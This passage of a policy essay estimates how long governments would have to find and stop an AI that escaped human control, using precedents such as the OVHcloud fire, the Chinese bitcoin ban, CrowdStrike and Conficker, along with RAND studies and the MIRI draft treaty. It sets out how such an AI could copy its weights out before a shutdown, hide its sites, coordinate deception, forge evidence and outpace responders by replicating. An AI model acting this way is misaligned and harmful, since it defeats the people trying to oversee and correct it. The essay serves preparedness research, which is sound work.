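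The incidents of 2026 suggest two values for *L*. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own agents, and the Australian agency responsible for the Medicare portal took 84 days to learn of the intrusion there. There is much less evidence about *D*. One guide is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It would give a government accused of breaking the rules 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too slow for AI.

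If detecting the escape took nine days and deciding how to respond took five, a two-week window would close before the response began. A one-year window would leave 351 days to respond, or 276 with the Medicare lag. An eight-year window would leave nearly all eight years.

### Switching computers off

Cutting the power to a building can take hours even when everyone knows which building it is. In March 2021 a fire broke out at a Strasbourg data centre owned by the French cloud company OVHcloud. The owner and the fire service both wanted the power off, but cutting it took about three hours because the site had no single switch for it. An AI trying to avoid shutdown would have plenty of time in three hours to copy itself elsewhere, since a one-terabyte file of weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Responders would therefore have to cut the network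 first.

Switching off a whole industry takes longer. In May 2021 the Chinese government told bitcoin miners, who run warehouses full of specialised computers, to stop. University of Cambridge researchers who track the industry put China's share of the world's mining at 44% that month, about zero in July and more than a fifth in September. They suspected that many miners had hidden their locations and carried on. A powerful state thus needed about two months to make the machines appear to be off, and many were probably still running. The miners were separate businesses, each protecting its own income, whereas an AI that controlled many sites could coordinate the deception.

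Repairing infected computers is harder still because there are so many of them. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that grounded flights around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, and staff had to restart many of them by hand. Six days later CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of the Windows machines running its software were back online. This was a very easy case because the broken computers were obvious, their owners urgently wanted to fix them, and the repaired machines did not break again.

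Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, is a better comparison because its operators adapted to the response. It infected millions of Windows computers, which checked a new list of 250 internet addresses each day for instructions. An alliance of companies and researchers formed in early 2009 to register those addresses before the operators could. The operators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the alliance had to persuade internet registries in more than 100 countries to help. The alliance largely succeeded, and the operators never made much use of the infected computers. Microsoft had published a fix before the worm appeared, but researchers at Delft University of Technology found nearly a million machines still infected six years later.

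The alliance against the Conficker worm contained it within months without removing it from infected computers. That was enough because an infected computer did nothing important without instructions. Each copy of an escaped AI would be able to plan on its own, so cutting the copies off from one another would hinder them without making them harmless.

An opponent that makes new copies also makes *E* longer. Suppose responders remove copies at a rate *q* and the AI replaces them at a rate *b*, both as a share of the existing copies per day. Starting from *N* copies, the time until about one is left is

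ln *N* / (*q* − *b*).

With 1,000 copies and *q* = 0.5, responders need about 14 days if the AI makes no new copies and 28 days if *b* is 0.25. If *b* reaches 0.5, they never finish. Precedents in which nothing resists the response correspond to *b* = 0, so they give the shortest plausible times.

### Finding the world's AI chips

Responders could switch off suspicious data centres much faster if they already had a list of them. The MIRI draft describes how countries could make one. A coalition led by the United States and China would monitor every cluster of chips above a certain size. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but catching an escaped AI would also require knowing where the chips are.

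Governments would find the clusters with more computing power than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips on the day the agreement takes effect, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of between 16 and 100 would take two years. Governments would never list single chips.

Large data centres are hard to hide. One with hundreds of thousands of H100s uses as much electricity as a small city and needs power lines that satellites can see. Inspectors could compare electricity use with chipmakers' sales records, question the technicians who maintain the cooling and visit any factory that used a suspicious amount of power. Because a few very large sites hold most of the world's AI computing power, Scher and colleagues expect most of the chips to be found quickly, though they expect most of the clusters to take longer to find.

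The one-day deadline assumes that governments already track clusters of more than 1,000 chips and have trained the inspectors. Sales records would also miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Unlike the other durations in this section, the one-day deadline comes from a plan that no government has tried.

Leaving the smallest groups of chips off the list matters more for stopping an escaped AI than for preventing training, which is the treaty's purpose. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a treaty against training can ignore one or two servers. An escaped AI only has to run, and if it could fit on a single eight-chip server, that server would not be on the list.

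The number of chips that matters also shrinks with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, after two years 16 chips could do the training that took 144 at the start. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, a step they concede is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

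Even a complete list would not show which site was running the AI. Under the draft, most chips would stay on for permitted uses, and inspectors would at first need continual physical access to check what the chips were running.

### Treaties and crash programmes

Countries that had no such agreement before an escape would have to negotiate one afterwards. The New START nuclear weapons treaty between the United States and Russia took 22 months, from the opening of talks in April 2009 to its entry into force in February 2011, even though it replaced an existing treaty. The US-Soviet treaty banning medium-range missiles took six and a half years. In 1963, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, and the ban took effect that October. They could agree quickly because they had already negotiated for eight years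 and knew exactly where they disagreed.

In arms-control talks, the opponents are present and usually want some kind of deal, and the missiles can't interfere. An escaped AI could interfere with talks on a treaty to stop it by reading the delegates' messages, forging evidence that one side was cheating, or offering a government something better than the treaty.

Some responses might require new technology, such as chips that can report what they are being used for. Crash programmes show how fast people can invent things when they have to. The American army took charge of the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942, and scientists tested the first bomb just under three years later, in July 1945. In 2020, volunteers received the first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine 65 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, thanks partly to years of research on related viruses. British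 regulators approved a different vaccine, the first to be thoroughly tested, about 11 months after the sequence was published. It took around another year for half the world's people to complete a first course.

Neither programme faced an opponent that interfered with it. Germany did not manage to sabotage the American laboratories, and a virus mutates but can't understand a vaccine trial and disrupt it. An AI that could break into computers might corrupt the test results, and engineers would have to work more slowly if they feared this.

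The table compares these durations with the three windows. It assumes that detection takes nine days and that leaders decide immediately, so it is close to the best case.

| Response | Precedent or plan | Duration | Two weeks (5 days left) | One year (356 days left) | Eight years (nearly all left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power to one known site | Strasbourg fire | 3 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
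| Find the largest chip clusters | MIRI draft, after preparation | 1 day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repair millions of computers | CrowdStrike outage | 6 days for 97% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Order an industry to switch off | Chinese bitcoin ban | 2 months, then partly undone | No | Partly | Partly |
| Find clusters above 100 chips | MIRI draft, after preparation | 100 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invent and approve a defence | Covid-19 vaccine | 11 months | No | Barely | Yes |
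| Agree a new treaty | New START; missile treaty | 22 months; 6½ years | No | No | Yes |
| Build a new kind of weapon | Atomic bomb | Nearly 3 years | No | No | Yes |
| Clean every infected machine | Conficker | Unfinished after 6 years | No | No | Doubtful |

If leaders took five days to decide, every answer in the two-week column would become "no". In the one-year column, the vaccine is the entry most sensitive to delay. It would be finished with about a month to spare after a nine-day lag, but about six weeks late after an 84-day lag.

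Most of the responses in the table could be finished well within eight years, but they might not work, because the AI would also have time to adapt to them.

### RAND on last resorts

If slower measures failed, a government might look for something drastic that it could do alone. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three such options for RAND, an American research organisation that often works on national security. He chose measures that the United States might carry out at short notice and that could reach the whole world.

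The most extreme response is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, and nobody can know how much damage the pulse would do without trying it. Vermeer calculates that covering even a tenth of the world's land strongly enough might take about 150 explosions. The explosions could wreck the power grids that people needed to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike.

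Shutting down the internet would slow an AI that was copying itself or coordinating its copies. But a government would need help from organisations that it mostly doesn't control, and a clever AI could find routes that ordinary users don't know about. Vermeer notes that a shutdown could only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down the remaining copies without using the internet themselves.

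His remaining option is to fight the AI with other software, either programs that spread and use up the computing power it needs or a specialised AI that hunts down and deletes its copies. He thinks this is relatively more likely to work, partly because the hunter could have whole data centres while the escaped AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But nobody has built such a hunter, and restrictions that kept it under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the escaped AI.

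Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to provide a reliable solution, partly because of the scenario he studied. He assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and that might already be able to survive without human maintainers. He also leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres. These would be among the best measures available against an AI that still needed people's electricity, and he says they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse when responders know where to aim. His study is therefore good evidence that people should not count on stopping the AI late in the window, but much weaker evidence about what they could do early on.

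#### Extinction as a separate deadline

Vermeer also led a RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction, and he describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Engineered diseases could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. An AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable with a few hundred million tonnes of extremely strong greenhouse gases, if it could produce them unnoticed.

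The team thought an AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, people who would help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without humans. It would need the last because killing the survivors would take further work after society had collapsed. This agrees with Cotra's view that extinction would normally come after self-sufficiency.

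But people could lose the ability to stop the AI long before they died out. The 800,000 survivors of a disease could not run the world's armies or search its data centres, so their survival would not mean the AI could still be stopped. The study is therefore more reassuring about human survival than about the time available for a response.

### What had anyone prepared?

In 2025, RAND ran the same crisis exercise four times to test how officials might cope with an escaped AI (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The participants, who included current and former American officials, played members of the National Security Council. Each session began after a simulated cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

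The week is part of the design and does not measure how long an investigation would take. The players' response to the uncertainty is more informative. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If an AI had escaped, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could not do both, so they thought it very important to find out quickly who was behind the attack. They also found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspicious data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Agreeing on such measures in advance would let a government start them before the investigation ended, which would shorten *D*.

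The players also doubted that the United States could identify infected machines and switch them off selectively, or carry out a coordinated shutdown at all. They said the country had neither planned for either response nor built the capabilities. These are the opinions of a few dozen people in two-hour sessions, but some had held senior posts in which they would have known of such plans.

In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks. Somani and colleagues warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

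Governments have since introduced some reporting deadlines. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers that sign it to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights, within five days of learning about it. A California law in force since January 2026 allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15-day deadline is longer than the two-week window, and the 24-hour deadline is a poor fit for an AI that hides because it depends on the danger being visible.

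The developers' preparations in 2026, such as OpenAI's tighter restrictions on access to weights, were mostly meant to prevent an escape. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that researchers were still working on kill switches that could stop rogue agents.

### Should people prepare, or plan to react quickly?

Vermeer concludes that it would be best to avoid ever facing a globally spread AI. He argues that governments should at least coordinate before a crisis, because a country acting alone at short notice would have only the bad options he studied. Scher and colleagues think a halt could work if countries agreed to it soon, but that it would become harder each year as chips spread and governments built secret data centres.

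Other supporters of preparation would not halt AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to put resilience ahead of either winning the AI race or slowing it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that defences strong enough to stop an escaped superintelligence would also protect people from a criminal or a government using one. The money spent on them would therefore not be wasted even if no AI ever escaped.

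The argument against relying on preparation is largely political. Twenty-four American experts on AI assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures in early 2025 for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They were not optimistic about most of the measures and grew more sceptical over three rounds of questions. Smith and colleagues think American policy is more likely to develop in response to particular crises than in advance of them. If they are right, detailed plans for an escape may go unused, while an actual emergency would release money and authority within days, as the pandemic did.

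Preparation can also target the wrong threat or require giving up too much. A plan for a sudden cyberattack would help little against an AI that spent years making itself useful. Vermeer himself opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and he considers the danger highly uncertain.

The time-to-spare formula suggests that both sides are right about different windows, since preparation would matter most in a short window and willingness to act would matter most in a long one. Acting faster after the escape can shorten only *D* and *E*. Preparation can also shorten *L*, and it can lengthen *W* by making the AI's next steps harder. In a two-week window, people could finish only the measures they had prepared, because *L* alone might take up most of the time. In an eight-year window, an unprepared world could still negotiate a treaty and count its chips if it discovered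 the AI in the first few years and stayed determined.

Since nobody knows which it would be, the case is strongest for starting with cheap preparations, such as deciding who may order a data centre disconnected, practising the disconnection, and keeping an up-to-date list of whom to call. A phone number could have saved most of the nine days that OpenAI's Medicare warning took to reach the Prime Minister's office. In a two-week window, a nine-day delay would leave the government five days to act.
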